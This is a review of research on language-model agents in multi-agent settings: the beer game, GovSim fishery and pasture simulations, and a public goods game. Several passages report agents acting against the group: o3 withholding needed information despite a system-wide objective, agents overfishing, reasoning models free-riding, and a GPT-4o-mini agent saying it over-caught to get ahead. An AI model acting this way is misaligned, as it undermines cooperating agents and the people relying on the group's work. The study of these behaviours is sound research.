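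An order-up-to retailer orders three cases in week 6 and four each week after that. The forgetful retailer reacts only when the extra case reaches the shelf in week 8, and then overcorrects by ordering three cases three weeks in a row. Its order falls to zero in week 18, rises to 11 in weeks 22 and 23, and returns to zero in week 25. The swings grow by about 15% a week, although the retailer makes only one mistake and follows a fixed rule afterwards.

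The outcome also depends on how strongly the player reacts. If the forgetful retailer closed only half of the gap on the shelf each week, the disturbance would die out. Croson and colleagues cite simulations in which neglecting the pipeline and ordering aggressively can together produce chaotic orders. *Complex behaviour in a production–distribution model* (1999) also reports chaos at realistic settings. In a chaotic chain, two runs that start almost alike drift apart even without further randomness.

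The linear model also lets orders fall below zero. A factory that normally brews four cases a week cannot cut its output by 50, so the figures in the table hold only for shocks that are small compared with normal orders. Forecasting still causes a bullwhip when orders cannot be negative. *The impact of forecasting on the bullwhip effect* confirms the main results in simulations with that restriction. But Mosekilde and Laugesen (2007) show in *Nonlinear dynamic phenomena in the beer model* that the floor at zero affects behaviour over time, allowing the game to switch abruptly from regular cycles to chaos.

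Long and colleagues' formula shows how a delayed chain can turn small errors into large ones, but they do not claim that language models follow it. The factor of 56 is not an estimate for Qwen-3 4B or any other model. Estimating the factor for a model would require measuring how an agent's orders respond to a small change in what it sees.

Evidence from a different kind of task suggests that feedback between language models can amplify small differences by itself. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss policy choices for 20 rounds. They removed all randomness from the computation, so exact reruns were identical, and then changed the scenario's wording or formatting but not its meaning. The committees' preferences still moved apart over the rounds, and the final recommendation often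 changed.

Shortening the agents' memory of past arguments from 15 to 3 slowed the divergence in all four scenarios tested, which suggests that reusing earlier arguments is part of the cause. In a supply chain, stock and unfilled orders similarly carry the effects of past decisions forward, but no prompt setting can shorten that history. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that even runs of a single agent diverge early, and that longer runs end up further apart.

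### Why voting did not help

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, first with 10 samples and then with 100. The spread between runs did not shrink, and extreme orders remained. Taking the median instead gave similar results.

They conclude that the problem is the agents' policy, the way an agent turns what it sees into an order, and that averaging cannot repair a faulty policy. Bay and Yearick (2026) argue more generally in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as the number of samples grows, the winner of a vote converges to the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. They analysed 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 mathematics problems. The correct answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems but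 won the vote for only 45%, and the vote had stopped improving by about 64 samples.

When a model's most common answer is wrong, voting over more samples makes the result worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that voting lowers accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested on small models. In the beer game, if an agent usually ignores the pipeline and orders 20 cases, a vote over 100 samples will also produce an order of 20.

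This explains why orders are still bad with voting, but not why they still differ between runs. All 30 runs begin in the same state, so if every vote produced the agent's most common answer, every run would contain the same bad orders. The linear model doesn't explain the differences either. Its bound is proportional to the variance of the shocks, so a vote that cut that variance to a tenth would also cut the bound to a tenth.

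Some votes must therefore come out differently in the same situation, as would happen with near-ties. Suppose a model answers 8 in 35% of samples and 12 in 30%, with the rest scattered over many other numbers. In a vote over 100 samples, 12 beats 8 about a quarter of the time. Four agents hold 100 votes in a 25-week game, and a different result in one early vote may be enough to make two runs diverge if the policy amplifies small differences as the forgetful retailer's does. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) looks for such near-ties between words in group discussions, where a tiny change can redirect the rest of the discussion.

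On this reading, the policy still needs to change, as Long and colleagues conclude, but it causes the amplification as well as the bad average. This also fits their finding that further training on the game shrank the spread. A direct test, which they don't report, would be to give the agent the same state repeatedly and count how often the vote changes.

### Do four copies of one model make independent errors?

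The linear model assumes that shocks are independent between stages and between weeks. Four copies of one language model might seem to violate this assumption, since copies tend to fail together. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), at least one of two copies failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 90% of those. This also happened in set-ups where neither copy saw the other's output, so one copy can't simply have passed its error to the other.

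*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that agents' errors have a correlation of 0.68 when the agents use the same model and 0.40 when they use different models. At 0.68, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models share more errors, and Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, finds that two wrong answers from one model match more often when reasoning is on.

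These results are compatible with Bay and Yearick's measurement of a correlation of only about 0.0007 between repeated attempts at the same problem, because the two kinds of study measure different things. Copies of a model have difficulty with the same questions, so their failures coincide across many questions. On any one question, the random variation in one copy's answer is almost uncorrelated with the variation in another's.

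The shocks in the linear model represent that random variation, so it is reasonable to assume they are independent between stages when the copies sample separately. It is less certain that they are independent between weeks, because each prompt includes the agent's last order, and an agent that has acted on an unusual interpretation of its situation may keep that interpretation.

The copies share the same policy, including its faults. A shared fault is present in every run, so it doesn't directly make the runs differ, but it does make all four stages amplify differences in the same way. Shared shocks, by contrast, could make the chain steadier. If all four targets in the worked example were off by the same amount in the same week, one stage's correction would partly cancel the next stage's reaction, and the factory's variance would be about 28 times that of one shock instead of 65 times.

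Mixing different models may not make a group more stable, even though it is the obvious way to avoid shared faults. In one scenario that Shimao and colleagues ran through commercial services, with the randomness setting at zero, they compared committees without roles. Between rounds 3 and 20, the distance between repeated runs grew about 1.5-fold for a committee of identical models and about fivefold for a mixed one. Giving the agents separate roles raised the growth to about 2.5-fold in the identical-model committee and lowered it to about 2.4-fold in the mixed one.

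## Why does the group do worse when each agent minimises its own cost?

A chain of agents can cost more than it needs to for three reasons. The agents may have conflicting objectives, so one saves money at another's expense. They may lack information that another agent has, which hurts them even if they all want the same thing. Or they may decide badly given their objectives and information. Studies of language-model agents tend to attribute a high system cost to one of these causes, but all three can produce the same orders.

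### One stocking decision

Suppose a supplier has to choose its stock before it knows demand, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. Each unit left over costs the supplier 0.5, and so does each unit short. Each unit short also costs the retailer 1.0 in lost sales. If the supplier stocks S units, it expects to have S²/200 left over and to be (100 − S)²/200 short, so:

supplier's cost = 0.5 × S²/200 + 0.5 × (100 − S)²/200

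system cost = 0.5 × S²/200 + 1.5 × (100 − S)²/200

The supplier's own cost is lowest at a stock of 50. The supplier and the retailer then pay 12.5 each, so the system cost is 25. The system cost is lowest at a stock of 75, where it is 18.75. But the supplier's own cost rises to about 15.6 at 75, so a supplier that minimises its own cost will choose 50.

Now suppose the retailer knows in advance whether demand will fall in the lower or the upper half of the range. The expected system cost depends on the supplier's objective and on whether it has this forecast:

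| The supplier minimises | Without the forecast | With the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cost | 25 | 12.5 |
| The system cost | 18.75 | 9.375 |

With these numbers, missing information raises the system's cost more than the conflict of interest does. A supplier that has the forecast but minimises its own cost costs the system less than one that minimises the system's cost without the forecast. The two problems are connected because the retailer pays only for shortages. It would always like the supplier to stock more, so it has a reason to announce high demand whatever it knows, and a supplier that realises this will ignore the announcement.

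The system's cost alone can't show whether an agent stocked too little because it minimised its own cost or because it made an error. A supplier that wants to minimise the system cost, but stocks average demand, also chooses 50 and also costs the system 25. GPT-4o ordered close to average demand in AIM-Bench's one-off stocking problem, where nobody else's costs were involved.

### Payments that align the supplier with the system

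The retailer could charge the supplier 1.0 for every unit short. The supplier would then stock 75 and bear the whole system cost of 18.75. That is 6.25 more than it paid before, so it would refuse unless the retailer also paid it a fixed fee of at least 6.25. The retailer saves 12.5 before the fee, so any fee between 6.25 and 12.5 leaves both better off.

In a simpler version with no fee, the retailer pays the supplier 0.25 for each unit left over, and the supplier pays the retailer 0.25 for each unit short. The supplier then bears half of every cost in the system, so the stock level that minimises the system's total cost also minimises the supplier's. Each side's cost is 9.375, a quarter less than at the start.

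Inventory theory has long used charges like these. Clark and Scarf (1960), in *Optimal Policies for a Multi-Echelon Inventory Problem*, found the best policy for a whole chain by starting with the stage nearest the customer and working upstream. At each stage they added a charge for the extra cost its shortages would create downstream. This splits one large problem into several small ones, each with an order-up-to target. The target applies to all stock at the stage, on its way there or further downstream, minus the customers' backlog, which is a wider count than a beer game player usually sees.

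Clark and Scarf assumed a single planner. In *Competitive and Cooperative Inventory Policies in a Two-Stage Supply Chain*, Cachon and Zipkin (1999) let a supplier and a retailer each choose a target to minimise their own cost. There is nearly always exactly one equilibrium, a pair of targets that neither firm wants to change alone, and it differs from the pair that is best for the system. Simple linear payments can remove the difference. Without them, the loss ranges from a fraction of a percent to an enormous amount, depending on the costs, so a chain doesn't necessarily do much worse when each firm minimises its own cost.

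*Decentralized Multi-Echelon Supply Chains* (Lee and Whang, 1999) sets out three requirements for a scheme for allocating costs when a firm delegates each stage of a supply chain to a manager. The managers' accounts should add up to the true system cost, each manager should gain by doing what is best for the system, and each should need only local information to do it. For one type of chain, the paper presents a scheme that meets all three requirements and includes reimbursement for shortages and an extra backlog penalty at the last stage before the customer.

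The beer game's rules already provide some of this alignment. Each stage pays for its own backlog, so it can't ignore the shortages it causes, but it doesn't pay for all of their consequences.

### Why a shared objective is not enough

In *Economic Theory of Teams*, Marschak and Radner (1972) studied groups whose members share a goal but have different information. A team's plan gives each member a rule for choosing an action based on what they see. In the best plan, each member's rule is the best response to the others' rules, but this can also be true of a worse plan, which no member can improve by changing only their own rule.

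Garrido-Merchán's two rescuers share one reward but can still get stuck in this way. When splitting up costs them 20 points, following their separate hints gives an average score of −0.4. If one of them switches to a fixed door while the other keeps following hints, they split up half the time and the score falls to −7. Neither can raise the score by changing alone, so without a common plan they can stay at −0.4, even though they would score 0 if they both switched to the same door.

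Finding the best joint plan is also extremely hard in general. Each agent's plan must specify an action for every history of observations it might have. With two possible observations and two actions per round, an agent has 31 possible histories over five rounds, and so 2³¹, or about two billion, possible plans. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint plans. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for two agents with a shared reward and a finite number of rounds, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

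That result is about the worst case and does little to explain bad play in the beer game. When demand is stable, an order-up-to rule at every stage does well without any search.

The human experiments suggest that plain error causes much of the trouble. Croson and Donohue's players shared one objective, yet their bullwhip was about as large as that of Jiang and colleagues' agents, which were each responsible for their own cost. People and language models differ too much for this comparison to measure the effect of the objective, but it gives no sign that own-cost objectives made the bullwhip much larger.

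### Were the upgraded agents selfish?

In the upgrade experiment by Jiang and colleagues, using a stronger model at any stage above the retailer made orders less steady. It also raised the whole chain's cost above that of the team with no upgrade, even though the upgraded stage's own cost fell. They call this self-interested behaviour and offer it as a second explanation for the bullwhip, alongside neglect of the pipeline.

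Jiang and colleagues' prompt instructs the agent to decide solely on the basis of its own state and gives the aim as "to minimize the cost". An agent that lowers the cost of its own stage is therefore following its instructions. To show self-interest, researchers would have to tell the agent to minimise the system cost and find that it still favoured its own stage.

The result shows that better play by one agent, measured by its own cost, can be worse for the chain. That is a problem for anyone who upgrades agents one at a time, whatever the agent's motive. The result doesn't show that the agent made a trade-off, because it couldn't see the other stages' stock or backlog. A wholesaler that orders in large bursts may keep its own backlog low and leave the distributor to cope with the bursts, without any reasoning about the distributor.

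Jiang and colleagues also report that the selfish pattern disappears when agents can see stock and backlog at every stage, and they conclude that information aligns the agents' incentives. But their prompt for that condition also asks the agents to use the information "to make globally optimal decisions", so it changes their objective as well as their information. The distinction matters because, in the stocking example, the forecast halves the system cost of a selfish supplier without making it any less selfish. A test that varied the objective and the information separately would show which change removed the selfish pattern.

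### How agents respond to their share of a reward

An experiment from July 2026 varies the objective alone. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, builds on Holmström's theory of teams, in which people choose efforts that nobody else can observe and divide what they produce. Someone who bears the full cost of an effort but receives only a share of its benefit will make too little effort. (The next section returns to this as free-riding.)

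In Malenfant's game, each of two agents has to choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one. To do so it must give up a local reward of 0.35 and pay a query cost k. In the version that isolates incentives, a script plays the partner, and a query guarantees team success, worth 1.0 in total. The agent receives a share α of that, so a query pays for the agent only if:

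α > 0.35 + k

With a query cost of 0.25 and an equal split, a query costs the agent 0.60 and earns it 0.50. The team would gain 0.40 from the query, but the agent would lose 0.10.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra followed their own payoff almost perfectly. Neither ever queried when doing so would lower its payoff by 0.05. When querying would raise its payoff by 0.05, Sol always queried and Nemotron did so in 404 of 405 decisions. Other models queried more often at a loss to themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 queried in 46% of all decisions where doing so would leave the agent worse off, and Fable 5 in 98%. Both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they had not misread the incentives, and some of their written reasons mention protecting the other agent from the unsafe option.

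So the same own-payoff objective can lead one model to act in narrow self-interest and another to help even when helping lowers its own payoff. That help may not carry over to a different setting. In the full game, with no script and a query cost of 0.15, both agents would earn 0.50 if both queried and 0.35 if neither did. Fable 5 queried in only 6% of cases, and its teams never succeeded at any query cost.

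Telling agents to pursue a group objective doesn't guarantee that they will. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a model exchanged pieces of information that they needed for their tasks. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the prompt asked every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a program that played perfectly, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%.

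Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to test whether the agents were unwilling or unable to cooperate. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of perfect play, so it could ask for what it needed and hand in finished tasks. When a program made the requests and left the agents to answer them, o3 reached 15%. They conclude that o3 was withholding information.

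The results for o3-mini make that reading less certain. In the ordinary game o3-mini answered 95% of requests, but its output fell from 50% to 17% of perfect play when the program sent the requests automatically. If only willingness mattered, automatic requests should not have lowered output. The program asks the listed holders for every missing piece each round, and some agents may have failed to keep up with the volume. Still, a small payment to the sender for each truthful answer improved the results of the models that shared least. Like the retailer's payment to the supplier, it made the helpful action benefit the agent that takes it.

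### Training on the costs of the game

An alternative to changing the prompt is post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Long and colleagues used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, to train a model on the outcomes of its own decisions.

In each training step, the current model plays a group of simulated beer games. GRPO then compares each order with the orders that the same stage placed in the same week of the other games. The reward is the cost that followed, with a minus sign, and the order's advantage is:

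advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes orders with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. Other common methods train a second network to predict future costs, which is hard to do well when delays are long and stock is hidden. GRPO avoids this by comparing each game with the others in its group.

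The designer still has to decide whose costs count. Suppose a group consists of four games, and the wholesaler ordered a different amount in week 10 of each:

| Game | Wholesaler's cost from week 10 | Other stages' cost | Advantage from own cost | Advantage from system cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 900 | +1.34 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 400 | 700 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
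| 4 | 600 | 300 | −1.34 | +1.34 |

Training on own cost would make the wholesaler's order from game 1 more likely, while training on system cost would make it less likely. In a less extreme case, where all the stages do well or badly together, both kinds of training would change an order's likelihood in the same direction.

Long and colleagues trained Qwen-3 4B on games with random demand and tested it on the classic game. One shared model learned from the decisions of all four stages, and copies then played the four roles separately, each given only its own local state. Over 30 games of 25 weeks each, the average system cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of the worst game from 2,847 to 1,353. The standard deviation fell from 26% to 13% of the average.

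Long and colleagues then trained four separate models, one for each stage, to minimise that stage's own cost. Together, these models did worse than the model with no training, and extreme orders still appeared late in the game. They conclude that optimising each stage locally does not produce a well-coordinated chain.

### Was it the reward or the pooling?

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the separately trained models also had separate weights. Each learned from one role, while the shared model learned from four.

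A more serious difficulty is that the reward's scope may not explain the gap between the successful and unsuccessful training. Long and colleagues describe their shared training as based on system-level rewards, but they tried four reward designs with it. These used either the agent's own cost or the system cost, counted over the whole game or only from the decision onward. The best of the four used the agent's own cost from the decision onward. If this version produced the fall from 1,585 to 952, then both the successful and the unsuccessful training rewarded agents for lowering their own cost. In the only comparison that changed the scope while keeping the weights shared, the own-cost reward did better.

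Long and colleagues argue that pooling the four stages' rewards lets the shared model learn how local orders affect the whole chain. Their update rule doesn't do this directly when each stage is rewarded for its own cost alone. The rule adds up four terms, each based on how one stage's orders affected that same stage's cost. None of them includes the effect of one stage's orders on another stage's cost, such as the wholesaler's effect on the distributor. In game 1 of the table above, the shared model would still learn to repeat the order that cost the other stages 900.

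Pooling can also help in simpler ways. The shared model trains on four times as many decisions from each game as a separate model would. The roles also require much the same skill, so a model that learns to count the goods on order at the factory can use that at the retailer too. Improving in one role also makes it a steadier partner in the others. Separate models each have to learn the skill from fewer examples, while their partners keep changing in different ways.

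None of this would produce cooperation if the agents' interests were sharply opposed. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train several open models on three two-player games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by exploiting the other. The models played against current and earlier versions of themselves, and each player's reward was its own payoff. They learned to play greedily in all three games, so training against copies of themselves did not offset the effect of the selfish reward.

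Compared with that result, the success of own-cost training in the beer game suggests that the stages' interests mostly coincide there, and that the untrained agents lost most of their money through bad ordering. This is an inference from two quite different experiments, but it fits the human evidence and the fact that every stage benefits from steady orders from below and reliable deliveries from above.

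Other work shows that separate training can fail even when all the agents have the same reward. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, trained small teams for mathematics and for answering questions with a search tool. Every agent in a team received the same reward for the final answer. The table gives average scores in percent:

| Task and model | One shared model, ordinary GRPO | Separate models, ordinary GRPO | Separate models, own baselines |
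|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 56.8 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Separate models did about as well as a shared one in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the team learned never to call its search agent, and its score fell sharply. Feng and colleagues trace such failures to using one average reward for agents that act in different situations. Suppose four of five attempts succeed, and the search agent acts twice in the failed attempt and once in each of two successful ones. The average reward is 0.8 over the attempts but only 0.5 over the search agent's actions. Measuring the search agent's rewards against 0.8 instead of 0.5 makes its updates too large and too erratic. Giving each agent its own average and standard deviation fixed the problem.

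This fault probably didn't cause the failure in the beer game, where each stage acts exactly once a week and Long and colleagues already compare each stage only with itself. But it shows that a team can do badly after separate training for reasons unrelated to selfish rewards.

A team reward can penalise one agent for another's mistake, which may explain why own-cost rewards worked better for the shared model. If the factory overreacts, the system cost rises, and the team reward then also penalises a sensible order by the retailer in the same game. Training needs many games to average out this noise. An own-cost reward gives a clearer signal about each decision but leaves out the decision's effect on other agents.

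Training on a shared reward can still improve the group's results despite the noise. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained one shared model to act as a group of up to nine cooperating agents and gave every agent the same credit for the group's result, without trying to work out who had contributed what. The average score on 16 benchmarks kept out of training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) combines a weighted team reward with a local reward for each agent. In its simplest version, the local reward depends only on whether the agent's output has a valid format.

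The beer game experiments did not include four separate models trained on the system cost, which would help show why separate training failed. If these models did as well as the shared model, selfish rewards would explain the failure. If they also did worse than the untrained model, the lack of pooling would be the likelier cause. The difference matters to firms that don't want to reveal their costs to one another. Long and colleagues recommend joint training only where system-wide cost data is available, but they trained their models on simulated games with invented demand. Separate firms could in principle use copies of one model trained on such a simulation without sharing their cost data.

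## What happens when agents draw on a shared resource?

When five agents fish the same lake, each can see how many fish are left, and overfishing shows up in the next month's stock. This removes most of the information problem, but the agents' interests still conflict, because an agent that holds back takes the whole loss itself and shares the benefit with everyone else. The agents may also miscalculate how much they can safely take. The beer game is nearly the reverse, because each stage sees little beyond its own stock, but steady ordering usually helps both the agent that does it and its neighbours.

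### One month in GovSim

The best-known test of this kind is GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

1. Harvest: all five agents privately choose a catch at the same time. If they ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time, until none are left.
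2. Discussion: a moderator announces what everyone caught, and the agents talk in a group chat.
3. Regrowth: the remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.

The game lasts 12 months but ends early if the stock falls below five tons. Each agent is prompted to maximise its own long-run income. Two other scenarios use the same numbers, but one is about shepherds sharing a pasture and the other is about factory owners polluting a river.

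The first harvest comes before the first discussion, so a group can empty the lake before anyone has said a word.

### The largest safe catch

If the stock is h and the agents catch H tons in total, next month's stock is:

next stock = 2 × (h − H), but never more than 100

The stock holds steady if the agents together take no more than half of it each month, because what remains then doubles. From a full lake of 100 tons, the five agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, which gives each agent 120 tons over 12 months.

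Suppose each of the five agents takes 11 tons and none adjusts. The last column shows the result if only one agent takes 11 tons and the other four take 10 each.

| Month | Stock if all take 10 | Stock if all take 11 | Stock if one takes 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| 3 | 100 | 70 | 94 |
| 4 | 100 | 30 | 86 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 38 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

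The damage builds up quickly because missing fish don't breed. Each month, the gap between the stock and 100 tons doubles, then grows by twice that month's excess catch. If each agent takes 11 tons a month, they try to catch 55 tons in month 4 but only 30 are left. They end with an average of 39 tons each instead of 120.

An early mistake is easy to repair. If each agent takes 11 tons one month, the group can refill the lake by taking eight tons each the next month. But an agent can still gain by taking more than its share. For each extra ton caught now, the group must catch two tons fewer next month to refill the lake. If all five agents share that reduction equally, each gives up 0.4 tons, so the agent that took the extra ton is still 0.6 tons ahead, even though the group's total catch over the two months falls by one ton.

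### Results from 2024 to 2026

Piatti and colleagues measured the survival rate, the share of runs that lasted all 12 months. They ran each scenario five times per model. GPT-4o had the highest rate, 53.3%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. Most of the smaller models emptied the resource in the first month or two.

The averages combine scenarios with very different survival rates. GPT-4o survived every run in the fishery, but only 20% on the pasture and 40% at the river. Claude 3 Opus survived 80% of its pasture runs but ruined the river in the first month every time. The pay-offs are the same in all three scenarios, so a fixed level of greed would not produce this pattern. Even in the fishery, GPT-4o's agents caught only about 71 of the possible 120 tons each.

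*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery with three runs per set-up. Models also tested in the original study passed or failed as before. Among the added models, DeepSeek-V3 survived every run and caught nearly the maximum, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month.

Other runs mixed the two models. All three runs with four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived. If one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each, the lake still starts the next month with 80 tons, which leaves the agents time to talk. In these runs, the GPT-4o-mini agent cut its catch after the others objected. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three survived. Good partners don't always prevent collapse, though. Groups of four GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

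Newer models still vary widely. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight of them in a harder version, in which each agent needs seven tons a month and drops out if it can't cover a shortfall. When the lake could feed everyone, GPT-5.4 Mini kept all five agents going for 12 months in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished every month and lasted 2.6 months on average. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, but its agents often caught too little to live on, and on average only 1.6 of the five were left at the end.

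These rates aren't comparable with those from 2024, partly because the seven-ton requirement gives agents a safe number to aim for. GPT-5.4 Mini's results match a catch of exactly seven tons per agent every month, which leaves 30% of the possible catch in the lake.

### The universalization prompt

Piatti and colleagues found that adding one sentence to the agent's memory before each harvest helped most models. The sentence states that if everyone takes more than F tons, the stock will shrink next month, and the program calculates F from the current stock. This approach is based on universalization, which means judging an action by asking "what if everybody does that?"

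The paper defines F as the safe total for the group, which would be 50 tons for a full lake. But the printed prompts for the pasture and the river use 10, which is one agent's share. Only the share makes sense in the prompts, since five agents taking 50 tons each would take 250 tons, far more than the lake holds.

The line comes close to being a decision rule. It doesn't order the agent to take F tons or less, but it does most of the work of a rule that says "take a tenth of the stock". It raised average survival by four months, leaving out two cases that were already at the maximum. Survival rates for five of the models changed as follows:

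| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% → 100% | 20% → 100% | 40% → 100% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 20% → 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% → 100% | 0% → 60% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% → 60% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 20% |

Curvo and colleagues saw similar gains. Their GPT-4o-mini agents went from one month to all 12.

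### Better motives or a supplied calculation?

The line also gives the agent the answer to a calculation, though its name suggests moral reasoning. The GPT-4o-mini results show how much that could matter. Each agent took exactly 20 tons in the first month without the line, and exactly 10 tons every month with it. The agents divided the fish equally in both cases, but the line reduced the amount they divided from the whole lake to the half that can regrow.

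However, in one conversation that Curvo and colleagues print, a GPT-4o-mini agent says it caught 20 tons to try to get ahead. It gave this reason after another agent had criticised its catch, so this may not be why it chose that amount.

Piatti and colleagues also tested the models' skills separately. When a model chose a catch without group discussion, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test kept the resource going longer, and so did models that were better at calculating the safe limit. These correlations are consistent with poor calculation causing many of the collapses, but they don't establish it, because a stronger model is likely to be better at everything, including negotiation.

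Piatti and colleagues tested only a sentence that combined the safe limit with a mention of what everyone does. A cleaner test would give one group of agents only the limit and another only the question "what if everybody does this?"

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, come close to the second half of that test. They left out the universalization line because it hands agents the reasoning from outside, and they allowed no conversation. Five copies of Qwen3.5-35B played with different instructions about how to reason. The figures are the average share of the 12 rounds that the resource lasted:

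| What the agent does before choosing | Share of rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Reasons about the situation and acts | 26.5% |
| Predicts the others' next actions | 32.2% |
| Infers the others' intentions | 16.4% |
| Forms and tests hypotheses about the others' strategies | 46.5% |
| Works out how the group should divide the task | 85.2% |

The last method, which Yuan and colleagues call Theory of Scene, has the agent judge whether the work is already divided and whether the group must divide the target among its members or act on it together. The agent then takes the part that matches its label. The same instructions are used for a cooking game, so they can't contain the fishing limit. The agents had to find a workable catch themselves, and they mostly succeeded.

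When Yuan and colleagues removed the question asking whether the work was already divided, survival fell to 58.1%. The agents then tended to divide the resource's full capacity, which looks like the same mistake GPT-4o-mini made. So Qwen3.5-35B seems able to do the arithmetic but often starts from the wrong total unless something prompts it to consider the group's plan.

Yuan and colleagues argue that thinking about the other agents can backfire, because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. The results for agents that inferred intentions fit this explanation, since they did worst of all. But predicting others doesn't always make things worse, as the other two methods that modelled the other agents did better than plain reasoning.

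### Stated relationships

An agent can know the safe limit and still exceed it. The clearest evidence comes from *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, August 2026), which keeps GovSim's rules unchanged and adds a description of how the agents feel about each other. One version gives each pair an attitude score from −1 (hostility) to 1 (affection). Other versions describe how much the agents trust each other or follow each other's proposals. Every agent sees all the scores.

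Shen and colleagues report a combined score out of 100, based mostly on survival and overuse, and don't list the harvests themselves. In three-agent games, changing every relationship from negative to positive moved the score by this many points:

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81 | +81 | +82 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +68 | +39 | +78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +37 | +37 | +38 |
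| Qwen-3 32B | +25 | +50 | −21 |

Each condition had only five runs, and for Qwen the attitude and influence results could be due to chance. For GPT-4.1, a gap of more than 80 points means the groups did very well with friendly relationships and failed almost completely with hostile ones. The stated relationships contain no information about fish, so a change in calculation skill can't explain the gap.

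Friendly descriptions don't reliably improve a group's score. In five-agent games, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with friendly relationships as with none, so much of the gap between friendly and hostile groups probably comes from hostility lowering scores. Llama 3.3 70B gained substantially in some set-ups, while the other two models sometimes gained and sometimes lost. Even telling agents that their relationships were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 three-agent comparisons. Any such description is therefore worth testing against a prompt that doesn't mention relationships at all.

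### Contributing to a common pool

A public goods game turns the problem round: agents decide how much to put in, and the calculation is easy. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used one in *Corrupted by Reasoning* to compare ordinary models with reasoning models. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds without talking. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and chooses how many to contribute. The program multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides them equally among the group:

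payoff = 20 − own contribution + 1.6 × total contributions ÷ number of members

In a group of seven, a contributed token returns only 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it, so the agent loses about 0.77 tokens while the group as a whole gains 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends up with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A single agent does best by free-riding, which means contributing nothing and collecting a share of what the others put in.

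The game also lets agents discourage free-riding. At the start of each round, every agent joins one of two groups, only one of which allows sanctions. Members of that group get another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent either gives the target one token or takes away three.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Share contributing 5 or less |
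|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| People, earlier experiment | 18.3 | not given |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

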